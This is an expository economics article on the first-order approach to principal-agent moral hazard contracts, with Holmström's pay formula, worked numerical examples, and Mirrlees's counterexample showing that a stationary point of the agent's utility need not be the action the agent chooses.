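# The first-order approach to designing incentives, and Mirrlees's critique of it

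## Hidden action and the two-level design problem

The first-order approach is a method in economic theory for finding the best reward scheme when the person who sets the reward (the principal) cannot see what the person who earns it (the agent) does. Economists call this problem moral hazard or hidden action. The agent will choose whichever action is best for them under the scheme. The method replaces this requirement with a simpler condition from calculus, that a very small change of action would bring the agent no gain. James Mirrlees (1999), in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, showed that this replacement can give wrong answers. He wrote the paper in 1975, when several economists were already using the method, and much later work on incentives concerns when the method is safe and what to do when it fails.

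### An owner and a manager

Suppose the owner of a firm hires a manager. The year's profit depends partly on the manager's work and partly on luck, and the owner sees the profit but not the work. In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) singled out stockholders and management as an especially important economic example of this relationship. He found the same structure between patient and physician, between landlord and sharecropper, and between the victim of a car accident and the driver who caused it. Economists usually call the hidden action effort, though it could also be choosing among projects or spending the firm's money on comforts.

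Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, set out a fixed order of events in five steps. The owner offers a contract. The manager accepts or refuses it. A manager who accepts then chooses an action a from a set A of possible actions. Chance settles the output x, which here is the profit, and finally the owner pays the wage w(x) the contract sets for that output. The owner makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, so there is no bargaining to model.

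The wage depends on x alone because x is all a court could check. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016) distinguishes what the parties can observe from what an outsider can verify. Even an owner who watched the manager all day might be unable to describe the right conduct in advance, or to prove afterwards that the manager had not followed it. The owner must also stand by the contract, because a manager who expected it to be replaced with a safe wage would have no reason to work. Stole (1993) points out in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* that both sides would usually gain by making that change once the manager has acted and before the profit is known, if the original contract was risky.

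When they sign the contract, the two parties have the same information, including each other's preferences and the odds of each output under each action. If the manager already had private knowledge, for instance about their own talent, the problem would be what Arrow calls hidden information. The odds take the form of a density f(x|a), which gives the relative likelihood of each output x when the manager takes action a; F(x|a) is the probability that output is x or less. Output must depend partly on luck, because otherwise the owner could infer the action from the output. For the same reason, the standard model assumes that any output possible under one action is possible under all of them, so the owner can never rule out an action by observing the output.

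A manager whose pay depends on luck has to rank gambles over pay. Expected utility theory, the usual assumption, says that the manager assigns a utility u(w) to each wage w, averages these utilities using the probabilities, and prefers the gamble with the highest average. A risk-averse manager has a concave u, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never lies above the graph. Each extra dollar then adds less utility than the one before. With u(w) = √w, an even chance of 0 or 100 has an expected utility of 5, the same as a certain wage of 25, although the gamble pays 50 on average. Jensen's inequality states the general rule that, for concave u, the expected utility of a gamble is never higher than the utility of its average. The owner, who is often richer or holds many investments, is risk neutral and considers only the average of profit minus wages.

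### The principal's problem

Working costs the manager c(a), measured in utility, and a job elsewhere would give the manager the outside utility U0. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, suggests thinking of the principal as proposing an action together with a contract that makes the agent happy to choose it. The principal's problem is then to choose w(·) and a so as to

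maximise ∫ (x − w(x)) f(x|a) dx

subject to

∫ u(w(x)) f(x|a) dx − c(a) ≥ U0,

∫ u(w(x)) f(x|a) dx − c(a) ≥ ∫ u(w(x)) f(x|a′) dx − c(a′) for every other action a′ in A.

The integral sign stands for an average over all outputs, each weighted by its likelihood. The line containing U0 is the participation constraint, which requires that the manager expect at least as much as the outside job offers. The last line is incentive compatibility, and it represents a separate inequality for each action the manager might take instead. With three possible actions there are two such inequalities, and with effort on a continuous scale there are infinitely many. None of them can be left out in advance, because a contract that makes the intended action better for the manager than idleness may still make it worse than some intermediate action. An action is implementable if some contract satisfies all of these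 inequalities.

The problem therefore has two levels. To know what a contract is worth, the owner must first solve the manager's problem of choosing the best action under it, and every change to the contract changes that problem. When two actions are equally good for the manager, economists conventionally assume the manager takes the one the owner prefers.

### Two cases without a conflict

Suppose first that the owner can see the action and write it into the contract. The owner can then name an action a, attach a ruinous penalty to every other, and forget about incentive compatibility. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, calls this a forcing contract. What remains is to find the cheapest pay that satisfies the participation constraint. Let λ be the Lagrange multiplier on that constraint, which is the amount by which the average wage must rise when the manager's required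 utility rises by one unit. Setting the derivative with respect to the wage at each output to zero gives

1 = λ u′(w(x)) for every x.

The right-hand side has to be the same at every output. Because u′ falls as the wage rises, only one wage satisfies the equation, so pay is constant, at the level where u(w) = U0 + c(a). Jensen's inequality gives the same result without calculus. The manager would prefer the average of any risky scheme to the scheme itself, so the owner can pay slightly less than the average and keep the difference. The owner then picks the action for which average output exceeds this wage by the most. Economists call the result the first best, the most the owner could achieve if the action were observable.

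Now hide the action again, but let the manager be risk neutral, with u(w) = w. The owner can sell the manager the output for a fixed price k, so that w(x) = x − k. The manager's expected utility from action a becomes

E(x|a) − k − c(a),

where E(x|a) is average output. The price k is the same whatever the manager does, so the manager picks the action a* that maximises average output minus the cost of producing it, which is exactly the first-best action when both parties are risk neutral. The owner sets k = E(x|a*) − c(a*) − U0, which leaves the manager with U0 and gives the owner the whole first-best gain. Every incentive inequality holds at once, however many actions there are, and nobody has taken a derivative. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls this a franchise contract; Arrow's version is a farm let at a fixed rent.

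The manager must be able to bear losses, since profit may fall short of k. A floor on pay, known as limited liability, can therefore rule out the sale. Risk aversion makes the sale unsuitable even for a manager with some savings. Arrow remarks that the president of a large corporation can hardly be held responsible for all the fluctuations in its income.

### Insurance against incentives

The remaining case is a risk-averse manager whose action is hidden. Constant pay insures the manager fully, but the manager's utility is then u(w) − c(a), so the manager chooses the action that minimizes c(a). Selling the output to the manager gives perfect incentives but puts all the risk on the party least suited to bear it. To get more than minimum effort, the owner must make pay vary with output, and must then offer a higher average wage for the manager to accept the risk.

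A small example shows how hidden effort raises the owner's wage costs. Output is either high or low, and the probability of high output is 0.8 with full effort and 0.4 with none. Full effort lowers the manager's utility by 2. The manager's outside utility is 10, and a wage w gives utility u(w) = √w. If effort were observable, the manager would need a utility of 12 from pay, so the owner would pay a constant wage of 144. When effort is hidden, the utility from pay must be at least 2/0.4 = 5 units higher after high output than after low, because working raises the chance of high output by only 0.4. To accept the job, the manager still needs an average utility of 12 from pay. The cheapest solution is a utility of 13 after high output and 8 after low, which means wages of 169 and 64. The average wage is then 148, which is 4 more than when effort is observable.

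Those 4 units are wasted, because neither side benefits from the risk. They can also change whether the owner wants effort at all. A manager who makes no effort costs 100, so full effort adds 44 to the wage bill if the owner can see it and 48 if not. If high output is worth 115 more than low output, effort adds 46 on average, so the owner would ask for it only if he can see it. Laffont and Martimort derive the range of cases in which the owner gives up on effort because it is hidden, for the general two-action model. They also show, for a particular utility function, that the extra cost grows with the manager's risk aversion, the cost of effort and the noisiness of output as a sign of effort. In the example, if idleness gave high output with probability 0.6, the utilities would have to differ by 10, and the extra cost would be 16 instead of 4.

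Adding one more action shows why incentive compatibility has to cover every action. Suppose the manager can also make a half effort, which costs 0.5 and gives high output with probability 0.65. The table lists the manager's expected utility, after the cost of effort, under three contracts.

| Manager's action | Cost | Chance of high output | Pay always 144 | Pay 169 or 64 | Pay 196 or 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
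| No effort | 0 | 0.4 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Half effort | 0.5 | 0.65 | 11.5 | 10.75 | 10 |
| Full effort | 2 | 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average wage under full effort | | | 144 | 148 | 160 |

The contract that was just enough to deter idleness now fails, because half effort gives the manager 10.75. To get full effort, the owner has to widen the gap in pay until half effort is no longer tempting, which raises the average wage to 160. The inequality against idleness is then slack, so the owner could drop it without changing the contract, but the owner learns this only by working out the numbers. If the disutility of half effort were 1.5 instead, half effort would give the manager 9.75 under the cheaper contract and make no difference.

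### Peaks, slopes and relaxed problems

When effort varies continuously, a table cannot list every action, so we write the manager's expected utility from action a under a given contract as a function, U(a). A stationary point is an action at which U has zero slope. A local maximum is an action that gives the manager at least as much expected utility as any nearby action, and a global maximum gives at least as much as any other action. An action is incentive compatible only if it is a global maximum. When U is smooth, a global maximum away from the ends of the scale is always a stationary point, but a stationary point may also be a local minimum, a level stretch on a slope, or a local maximum that is not global.

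Concavity removes the ambiguity, because every stationary point of a concave function is a global maximum. The slope of such a function never increases from left to right, so the function cannot rise again once its slope has reached zero. Whether U is concave depends on the contract and on how effort changes the probabilities f(x|a). The manager's risk aversion does not guarantee concavity, because it makes u concave in money, whereas U is a function of the action, which enters through f(x|a) and the cost c(a).

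Concavity also helps with the owner's half of the problem. A convex program minimises a convex function (one whose negative is concave) over a convex set (one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points), and any local solution is also a global one. The search for the cheapest contract that induces a given action does not look like a convex program, because the concave function u appears on both sides of each incentive inequality. Laffont and Martimort make it convex by having the owner choose the utility v(x) = u(w(x)) at each output and compute the wage afterwards. The constraints are then linear in v, and the wage is a convex function of v. The example above used the same method, solving for utilities of 13 and 8 before converting them into wages. Convexity is generally lost if the action can vary too.

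A relaxation of a constrained problem is a version with some constraints removed or weakened. Relaxing the principal's problem gives the principal more contracts to choose from, so the best value stays the same or goes up. If the relaxed solution satisfies the original constraints, it also solves the original problem. If it does not, its value is an upper bound on the original problem's value, and the contract may be useless because the agent would respond with a different action.

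### The first models

Spence and Zeckhauser (1971), in *Insurance, Information, and Individual Action*, compared an insurer who sees a customer's action with one who sees only the resulting income, and found that the second must give up some risk spreading to preserve incentives. They described the customer's choice by a zero-slope condition, and noted in a footnote that this is correct if, for example, utility is everywhere concave in the action. Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, stated the principal's problem in general terms and used the same kind of condition. In his model the act itself has no cost, so the two sides disagree only because of their attitudes to risk. Mirrlees, in papers of 1974 and 1976, introduced costly effort and treated the agent as choosing a probability distribution over output, written f(x|a), which became the standard formulation. Holmström (1979)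 adopted this formulation and again replaced incentive compatibility with a zero-slope condition. His derivation needed the agent's best action under the optimal contract to be unique, and he wrote in a footnote that he had to leave open whether it was.

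## The first-order approach and the pay formula it yields

The zero-slope condition that these early models shared is known as the first-order approach. Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, defines it as a relaxation of the principal's problem that requires the intended action only to be a stationary point of the agent's utility, rather than a maximum.

The agent's expected utility under a contract w is

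U(a) = ∫ u(w(x)) f(x|a) dx − c(a).

If the agent works slightly harder, the wage attached to each output stays the same. Only the likelihood of each output and the cost of effort change, so the slope of U is zero when

∫ u(w(x)) f_a(x|a) dx = c′(a).

Here f_a(x|a) is the rate at which the likelihood of output x changes with effort. The left-hand side is the agent's gain in expected utility from pay when he works a little harder, and c′(a) is the disutility of the extra work. The relaxed problem is to maximise the principal's expected profit subject to the participation constraint and this equation. It applies to actions strictly inside the agent's range, since constant pay is enough to induce the action with the least disutility.

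### One equation in place of infinitely many

The first-order approach replaces the list of incentive inequalities with an equation that involves only the intended action. The principal can then solve the problem using ordinary calculus and two Lagrange multipliers. Hart and Holmström (1986), in *The Theory of Contracts*, observe that even a second incentive multiplier makes it hard to say whether pay rises with output, and that a general formula with many such multipliers has little value.

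They also explain what the replacement amounts to. The principal treats the agent as if the densities on offer were not the true f(x|a) but their straight-line approximation around the intended action a*,

f(x|a*) + (a − a*) f_a(x|a*),

with a cost that also rises in a straight line. In this imaginary problem the agent's expected utility is a straight line in a. If its slope is zero, all actions are equally good and no deviation pays, however large. The true densities may bend away from the approximation, and an agent who has no reason to make a small change may then have a reason to make a big one.

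In Stole's description of the approach, the economist first solves the relaxed problem and then checks whether the resulting contract is incentive compatible. Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, call the approach valid, for a given action and outside utility, if every solution of the relaxed problem also solves the original one. The check is easy in a numerical example, where one can plot U(a) and look for a higher peak, but a general theorem about contracts needs an argument that covers every case.

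Mirrlees made the method easier to apply by writing the model with the agent choosing a density. Earlier authors wrote output as a function of the action and a random state of the world. In that form, a change of action changes the output in each state and therefore the wage, so the zero-slope condition contains the slope of the contract. Holmström's 1979 paper shows why this is awkward. Suppose that output equals effort plus a random amount spread evenly between 0 and 1. The principal can pay the first-best wage whenever output is at least a* and impose a harsh penalty otherwise. An agent who chooses a* never suffers the penalty, so the contract achieves the first best, but it jumps at a* and has no slope there. Holmström credits the point to Frøystein Gjesdal and adds that two earlier papers, one of them by Spence and Zeckhauser, gave incorrect solutions for examples of this kind. Using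 densities avoids differentiating the contract, though the density must still change smoothly with effort. The assumption that the same outputs are possible under every action rules out the evenly spread example.

### Deriving the formula

Fix the action a that the principal wants and look for the best contract that goes with it. Attach a multiplier λ to the participation constraint and a multiplier μ to the zero-slope condition. The Lagrangian is

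L = ∫ {[x − w(x) + λ u(w(x))] f(x|a) + μ u(w(x)) f_a(x|a)} dx − λ [U0 + c(a)] − μ c′(a).

The wage at one particular output x appears only in the terms for that output, so the principal can choose each wage separately. Those terms are

−w f(x|a) + λ u(w) f(x|a) + μ u(w) f_a(x|a).

The first is the expected cost of the wage, the second its contribution to the agent's willingness to accept the job, and the third its contribution to the incentive to work. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

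−f(x|a) + λ u′(w) f(x|a) + μ u′(w) f_a(x|a) = 0,

and dividing by u′(w) f(x|a) gives the pay formula,

1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ f_a(x|a)/f(x|a) for every x.

The left-hand side is the monetary cost of giving the agent one more unit of utility at output x. If an extra dollar adds a tenth of a unit, a whole unit costs about ten dollars. This cost rises with the wage, because a risk-averse agent gains less from each further dollar. The principal should therefore pay more at outputs where the right-hand side is larger. If the principal is also risk averse, the numerator on the left becomes the principal's marginal utility of money, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

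The multiplier λ is, as before, the rate at which the average wage rises as the agent's required utility rises. It also equals the average of 1/u′(w(x)) over all outputs, because the term containing μ averages to zero. This follows because the densities for every action add up to one, so the changes f_a must add up to zero. The multiplier μ is the rate at which the average wage rises as c′(a) rises, with c(a) held fixed. If μ were zero, the formula would reduce to 1 = λ u′(w), the condition for constant pay when the principal can observe the action.

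The earlier example of the owner and manager provides a check on the formula. With only two actions there is no slope, but the same steps give a formula with 1 − f(x|no effort)/f(x|full effort) in place of f_a/f. High output has probability 0.8 with full effort and 0.4 with none, so this term is 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 after high output and 1 − 0.6/0.2 = −2 after low. With u(w) = √w, the price of utility 1/u′(w) is 2√w, which is 26 at the wage of 169 and 16 at the wage of 64. The formula then gives λ + 0.5μ = 26 and λ − 2μ = 16, so λ = 24 and μ = 4. Raising the manager's outside utility slightly would therefore cost the owner λ = 24 per unit, and the price of incentives is μ = 4.

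### Paying for evidence of effort

The ratio f_a(x|a)/f(x|a), called the score, is the derivative of log f(x|a) with respect to a. It therefore measures the proportional change in the likelihood of x as effort rises. If the score is 0.1, raising effort by 0.01 units makes x about 0.1% more likely. Statisticians use the score to estimate an unknown parameter from data. If a were unknown, they would raise their estimate of it after seeing an output with a positive score and lower it after seeing one with a negative score.

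Let ŵ be the constant wage at which 1/u′(ŵ) = λ. When μ is positive, the agent receives more than ŵ at outputs with a positive score and less at outputs with a negative score. Holmström interprets the size of the score as a ratio of benefit to cost. Moving the wage at x away from ŵ strengthens incentives in proportion to f_a but costs the principal in proportion to f, because f determines how often the agent bears the risk. Georgiadis (2022) writes in *Contracting with Moral Hazard* that the principal attaches large payments to outputs that are informative but rare.

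The comparison with statistics is imperfect because the principal, having designed the contract and knowing the agent's preferences, already knows which action the agent will take. When output is low, the principal learns nothing about effort but cuts the agent's pay anyway. Holmström conceded in a footnote that the statistical reading is therefore "not quite accurate", though he thought it matched how people reason in practice. In his Nobel lecture, he called it quite surprising that the best contract looks as if the principal were drawing inferences.

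The resemblance arises because the agent chooses an action after seeing the contract. An agent considering slightly less effort weighs how it would change the odds of each wage, which depends on f_a. To discourage slacking, the principal has to attach low wages to the outputs that slacking makes more likely. An investigator would look at the same outputs for evidence of slacking, but the principal has to set the wages before the agent acts and then pay the low ones, when those outputs occur, to an agent who has not slacked.

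Hart and Holmström make the resemblance exact for two actions. Imagine an outsider who believes with probability γ that the manager worked, and who updates this to γ′(x) after seeing output x. The formula becomes

1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ (γ′(x) − γ) / (γ′(x)(1 − γ)).

In the example, an outsider who starts at γ = 1/2 moves to 2/3 after high output and to 1/4 after low output. The fraction then equals 0.5 and −2, as before. Low output changes γ more than high output does, so the wage of 64 is further below ŵ = 144 than the wage of 169 is above it. The same reasoning shows when a further signal, such as a supervisor's report, is worth including in the contract.

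### When higher output earns higher pay

The wage depends on output only through the score, so nothing so far guarantees that pay rises with output. The monotone likelihood ratio property is the assumption that the score rises with x. If it holds and μ is positive, the right-hand side of the pay formula rises with x. The left-hand side, 1/u′(w), must then rise too, and because it increases with the wage, w(x) rises with x. Hart and Holmström credit Paul Milgrom with bringing the property into economics from statistics in 1981.

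The name comes from an equivalent definition. For any two effort levels, the likelihood of x under the higher level divided by its likelihood under the lower one must rise with x. Georgiadis, in *Generalized Principal Agent Problem*, derives the statement about scores from this definition. The logarithm of the ratio, log f(x|a + h) − log f(x|a), rises with x for every positive h. Dividing it by h and letting h shrink to zero gives the score.

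The monotone likelihood ratio property implies that more effort raises the probability of output exceeding any given level. Assuming only this weaker condition is not enough, because it does not imply the property, as an example from Stole shows.

| | Low output | Middle output | High output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with high effort | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability with low effort | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
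| Two-action version of the score | −0.25 | −3 | 0.8 |

High effort makes low output less likely and high output more likely. But the middle output is by far the best evidence of low effort, so the agent earns the least for it, even less than for low output. Something similar can happen when output depends mainly on whether times are good or bad. Holmström notes that an output between the two typical levels may show that the agent slacked in good times. If the agent can destroy output at will (free disposal), one with the middle output would throw some away to earn more under such a contract. The principal can therefore use only contracts in which pay never falls as output rises.

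Heavy-tailed noise also breaks the property. Suppose output x is effort a plus noise from Student's t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but produces extreme values more often. Azevedo and Wolff give the score for this case as (d + 1)(x − a)/(dσ² + (x − a)²), where d sets how heavy the tails are and σ sets the spread. The score rises through the middle of the range, peaks at σ√d above the mean and then falls towards zero. A spectacular result is mostly a sign of luck, so under the formula the agent earns less for it than for a merely very good one.

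Even where the property holds, it establishes only that pay rises with output, not the shape of the pay schedule. Hart and Holmström point out that output matters to the contract as information, not as a physical quantity. In a two-action problem where the best wage rises with output, one can measure output on a new scale that stretches some ranges and shrinks others without changing the order. The evidence is the same, so the agent should receive the same wage in the same circumstances, but the graph of pay against the new measure has a different shape. A suitable scale can make the best contract a straight line or almost any other rising curve.

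### Why the price of incentives is positive

All of this requires μ to be positive. The zero-slope condition is an equation, so its multiplier can have either sign, whereas the multiplier on an inequality has a known sign. If μ were negative, the principal would pay the agent less when the evidence of effort was better.

Holmström ruled this out with an argument about the principal's choice of action. For a risk-neutral principal it runs as follows. At the best action, the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to a is zero. The term with λ drops out because the agent's utility has zero slope, which leaves

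∫ (x − w(x)) f_a(x|a) dx + μ U″(a) = 0.

The integral is the rate at which the principal's profit would rise if the agent worked harder under the same contract. U″(a) is the second derivative of the agent's expected utility, and it cannot be positive if a is the agent's best action.

Suppose that μ is zero or negative. By the pay formula, the wage is then at most ŵ wherever f_a is positive and at least ŵ wherever f_a is negative, so the integral is at least as large as it would be if the wage were ŵ at every output. Under that constant wage, the integral equals the rate at which average output rises with effort, because the changes in likelihood add up to zero and the wage therefore cancels. Holmström assumes that this rate is positive, so the integral is positive. The second term is the product of two numbers that are zero or negative, so it cannot be negative. The sum is therefore positive,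 which contradicts the equation, so μ must be positive.

Because μ is positive, the integral in the same equation is also positive, so the principal would profit if the agent worked harder than the contract induces. Hart and Holmström take this as a prediction that employers will generally want more effort than they are paying for.

The step that uses U″(a) needs care. The relaxed problem requires only a zero slope, and at a local minimum U″(a) could be positive. Stole warns that the proof therefore assumes that the approach is valid, and that anyone who uses μ > 0 to prove validity argues in a circle. He also gives a proof by Ian Jewitt that avoids the difficulty when the principal is risk neutral. Multiply both sides of the pay formula by u(w(x)) f(x|a) and add up over all outputs. Using the zero-slope condition and the fact that λ is the average of 1/u′(w), one obtains

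μ c′(a) = the covariance of u(w(x)) and 1/u′(w(x)).

Both quantities rise with the wage, so their covariance cannot be negative. It could be zero only if pay were constant, which would give no incentive to work. In the two-action example the covariance is 8, which is the multiplier μ (4) times the effort cost (2).

### Logarithmic utility and normally distributed output

Let u(w) = log w, and let output be normally distributed with mean a and standard deviation σ. Since u′(w) = 1/w, the left-hand side of the formula is simply the wage. The logarithm of the normal density is −(x − a)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and differentiating with respect to a gives the score (x − a)/σ². The formula becomes

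w(x) = λ + μ (x − a)/σ².

Pay is linear in output. It equals λ when output is average, and each extra unit of output adds μ/σ². We can solve for the multipliers λ and μ using the participation constraint and the zero-slope condition.

The line cannot extend below an output of a − λσ²/μ. It would require a negative wage there, but 1/u′(w) is always positive, so no wage satisfies the formula. Azevedo and Wolff avoid the problem by giving the agent initial wealth w0 and forbidding negative pay. The formula then determines wealth plus wage, and the principal pays zero wherever it would give less than w0. The contract therefore pays nothing up to a threshold output and then rises in a straight line, like a stock option.

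The straight line depends on both assumptions. With u(w) = 2√w and the same normal output, the wage is the square of a linear function of output, so each extra unit earns more than the last. With constant absolute risk aversion, where the agent's aversion to a gamble of fixed size does not depend on wealth, the wage is the logarithm of a linear function of output and rises more slowly as output increases. Azevedo and Wolff show that, when the first-order approach is valid, logarithmic utility also gives linear pay above the floor for exponential, Poisson, binomial and gamma distributions of output, because the score is linear in output for each. In one of their examples with normal output, the approach fails and the best contract is visibly curved.

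### What Holmström claimed, and what others assumed

Holmström did not claim to have proved the formula in general. He thought the uniqueness his derivation needed was very difficult to establish except in specific problems.

He did establish it for the example he worked out. A repairman's effort a determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down, and the running time x follows an exponential distribution with mean a. The repairman has u(w) = 2√w and c(a) = a². The score is (x − a)/a² and 1/u′(w) is √w, so the formula makes √w a linear function of x. With λ = 1/2, the solution is a = 1/2 and

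w(x) = (1/4 + x/2)².

Under this contract, a repairman who chooses any effort a expects utility 2(1/4 + a/2) − a², or 1/2 + a − a². This function is concave and peaks at a = 1/2, so no other effort gives him as much, and the relaxed solution solves the original problem. Holmström made this check in a footnote. It succeeds because expected utility from pay is linear in effort in this example, which the general model does not guarantee.

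Harris and Raviv used a first-order condition for the agent before Holmström did, and the practice continued. Rogerson called the approach "generally invalid" in 1985. A year later, Hart and Holmström reported that replacing incentive compatibility with the first-order condition had been standard, but warned that this sometimes picks a contract under which the agent would choose a different action from the one intended. Georgiadis still describes the replacement as standard in his 2022 survey, and adds in a footnote that it loses nothing if and only if the agent's expected utility is differentiable and has a single peak. A single peak is sufficient, but the "only if" is too strict for the definition of validity used here, because a second, lower peak doesn't make the approach invalid. Azevedo and Wolff find optimal contracts under which the agent's expected utility has several local maxima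 and the approach is still valid.

They also say that nearly all the early work assumed the first-order approach was valid, and they list papers from 2008 to 2024 that do the same. Many applied economists have avoided the question by giving the agent only two effort levels or allowing the principal to offer only linear contracts.

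## Mirrlees's counterexample: why a stationary point is not enough

The relaxed problem requires only that the agent's utility be flat at the intended action, so it allows some pairs of contract and action in which the agent would get higher utility from a different action. The agent would not choose the intended action in such a pair. If the principal's payoff, calculated as if the agent did choose it, is higher than in every pair where the agent really would, the solution of the relaxed problem is wrong.

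### A bonus for reaching a quota

Let output be normally distributed with mean a and standard deviation 1, and let effort cost the agent a²/2. The agent is risk neutral and receives a bonus b if output reaches 4. Write Φ for the standard normal distribution function and φ for its density. The agent's expected utility is

U(a) = b Φ(a − 4) − a²/2,

and its slope is zero when b φ(a − 4) = a. Suppose the principal wants an effort of 4.5. Since φ(0.5) = 0.352, the bonus has to be 4.5/0.352, or about 12.78. An extra 0.01 of effort then raises the expected bonus by 0.045 and costs 0.045. The second derivative at 4.5 is −3.25, so the point is a local maximum, and the agent loses by any small change in either direction.

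The agent would nevertheless choose to do nothing. At an effort of 4.5 the chance of the bonus is 0.69, so the expected bonus is 8.84, while the effort costs 10.125. The agent's utility is −1.29, compared with almost exactly zero for doing nothing. The zero-slope condition ensures only that the last small increase in effort adds as much to the expected bonus as it does to the cost. Much of the earlier effort adds less than it costs, because the chance of the bonus is an S-shaped function of effort. Going from 0 to 2 costs the agent 2 and raises the chance of the bonus only from 0.00003 to 0.023.

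If the outside utility is 0, this contract violates the participation constraint, because the agent's expected utility from the intended effort is −1.29. Adding a fixed salary of 1.29 satisfies the constraint and leaves the slope unchanged. The salary and bonus together are therefore feasible in the relaxed problem, but an agent offered both would take the salary and exert no effort.

To repair the scheme, the principal has to lower the quota. For a quota q, the bonus that gives zero slope at 4.5 is 4.5/φ(4.5 − q), so the expected bonus is

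4.5 Φ(4.5 − q)/φ(4.5 − q),

which rises as q falls. It covers the cost of effort once the quota is down to about 3.87, where the bonus is about 13.8. Raising the bonus alone would not do, because with the quota still at 4 the agent's upper peak would move above 4.5. The table compares the original bonus with one just past the break-even point.

| Effort | Utility with quota 4, bonus 12.78 | Utility with quota 3.86, bonus 13.84 |
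|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −0.48 | −0.47 |
| 2 | −1.71 | −1.56 |
| 3 | −2.47 | −1.80 |
| 4 | −1.61 | −0.31 |
| 4.5 | −1.29 | 0.10 |
| 5 | −1.75 | −0.42 |

At the break-even quota, the average payment to an agent who works is about 10.13, almost the same as under the original bonus with its salary of 1.29. The repaired scheme pays nearly all of this only when output reaches the quota, so an idle agent gets almost nothing.

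This example shows that a false pair can satisfy the zero-slope condition, but it does not show that the relaxed problem would select one, since the principal might prefer another contract. Mirrlees gave an example in which the solution to the relaxed problem is itself a false pair.

### Mirrlees's example

*James A. Mirrlees*, the curriculum vitae published by the Nobel Prize when he received the award, lists his paper as a 1975 mimeograph from Nuffield College, Oxford. The *Review of Economic Studies* published it as Part I in January 1999. Economists could therefore read the critique four years before Holmström published his derivation of the pay formula, and 24 years before it appeared in a journal.

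The example leaves out wages, output and the participation constraint. The principal picks a number z, which stands for the contract, and the agent responds with a number a. The principal wants z to be close to 2 and a to be close to 1, and so minimises the loss

(z − 2)² + (a − 1)².

The agent maximises

U(a) = z exp(−(a + 1)²) + exp(−(a − 1)²).

This function is a sum of two bell-shaped humps, one centred on a = −1 with height z and the other centred on a = 1 with height 1. When z is greater than 1 the left hump is the taller, and the agent should go there. A short calculation confirms it. For any action a,

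U(−a) − U(a) = (z − 1)[exp(−(a − 1)²) − exp(−(a + 1)²)].

If a is positive, the square bracket is positive. So when z exceeds 1, every positive action is worse for the agent than the negative action of the same size, and the agent chooses a negative action. When z is below 1, the agent chooses a positive action. At z = 1 the two humps are equally high, so the agent is indifferent between two actions that differ only in sign.

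Now apply the first-order approach. Setting the derivative of U to zero gives

z (1 + a) exp(−(a + 1)²) = (1 − a) exp(−(a − 1)²).

Dividing, and using (a + 1)² − (a − 1)² = 4a, we get the stationary curve

z = ((1 − a)/(1 + a)) exp(4a).

As a rises from −1 to 1, z falls from very large values to 0.34 at a = −0.707, climbs to 2.90 at a = 0.707, and then falls to zero. The curve therefore gives three actions for any z between 0.34 and 2.90. The outer two are the tops of the humps, and the middle one is the bottom of the valley between them.

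The solution to the relaxed problem is the point on this curve with the smallest loss. At that point, z = 1.991, a = 0.895, and the loss is 0.011. But z is well above 1 there, so the agent instead chooses a = −0.980, on the left hump, and gets a utility of 2.01 rather than 1.04. The principal's loss is then 3.92, about 350 times the loss in the relaxed solution.

The true optimum is z = 1. The action at the top of the right hump is the positive solution of 1 + a = (1 − a) exp(4a), which is a = 0.9575, and the loss is 1.002. Any higher z sends the agent to the left hump and raises the loss above 3.8. Lowering z keeps the agent on the right and improves a slightly, but it moves z further from 2, which increases the loss by more. At z = 1 the agent is indifferent between the two humps, and we assume that the agent chooses the one the principal prefers. Without this assumption, the principal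 would offer slightly less than 1.

*Smoothing SQP methods for solving degenerate nonsmooth constrained optimization problems* (2014) provides a numerical check by testing an algorithm on the example. The algorithm requires the agent's payoff to equal the best payoff available under the contract, in addition to the zero-slope condition. Started from z = 0.5 and a = 0.3, it stopped after eight steps at z = 1 and a = 0.9576.

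No choice of z would make the agent take the relaxed solution's intended action of 0.895. Kirkegaard (2012), in *Local Incentive Compatibility in Moral Hazard Problems*, works out which actions a contract can induce. In the notation used here, no contract induces an action strictly between −0.9575 and 0.9575.

### Adding the second-order condition

A natural response is to require that the agent's utility also curve downwards at the intended action, which excludes minima. In Mirrlees's example this changes nothing. The derivative of U can be written as

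U′(a) = 2(1 + a) exp(−(a + 1)²) [((1 − a)/(1 + a)) exp(4a) − z],

so for actions above −1 a point on the stationary curve is a local maximum wherever the curve is falling. It is falling at a = 0.895, since that is beyond 0.707. The relaxed solution therefore satisfies the second-order condition already. The competing action is far away on the other hump, and no derivative taken at 0.895 contains any information about it.

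*A general solution method for moral hazard problems* (Ke and Ryan, 2018) gives an example with simpler algebra. The principal's payoff is za − 2a², the agent's is −za − (a² − 1)², and a lies between −2 and 2. The derivative of the agent's payoff with respect to a is zero when z = 4a(1 − a²). Substituting this into the principal's payoff gives 2a² − 4a⁴, which is largest at a = 1/2 and z = 3/2 (or a = −1/2 and z = −3/2) and would give the principal 0.25.

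In this case the second-order condition does exclude the relaxed solution. The second derivative of the agent's payoff is 4 − 12a², which equals 1 at a = 1/2, so the agent would be at a local minimum. Faced with z = 3/2, the agent chooses a = −1.15 instead, and the principal gets −4.38. If we also require that the second derivative not be positive, the best remaining point is close by, at a = 0.577 and z = 1.54. The principal would get 0.22 if the agent chose that action, but the agent again prefers an action below −1. The true optimum is z = 0 with a = 1 or a = −1, which gives the principal −2.

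### Why checking every candidate also fails

Someone who distrusts the relaxed solution could find the true optimum by the usual calculus method only if it were a stationary point of the relaxed problem. They would compute all the stationary points, discard those with an action the agent would not choose, and keep the best of the rest.

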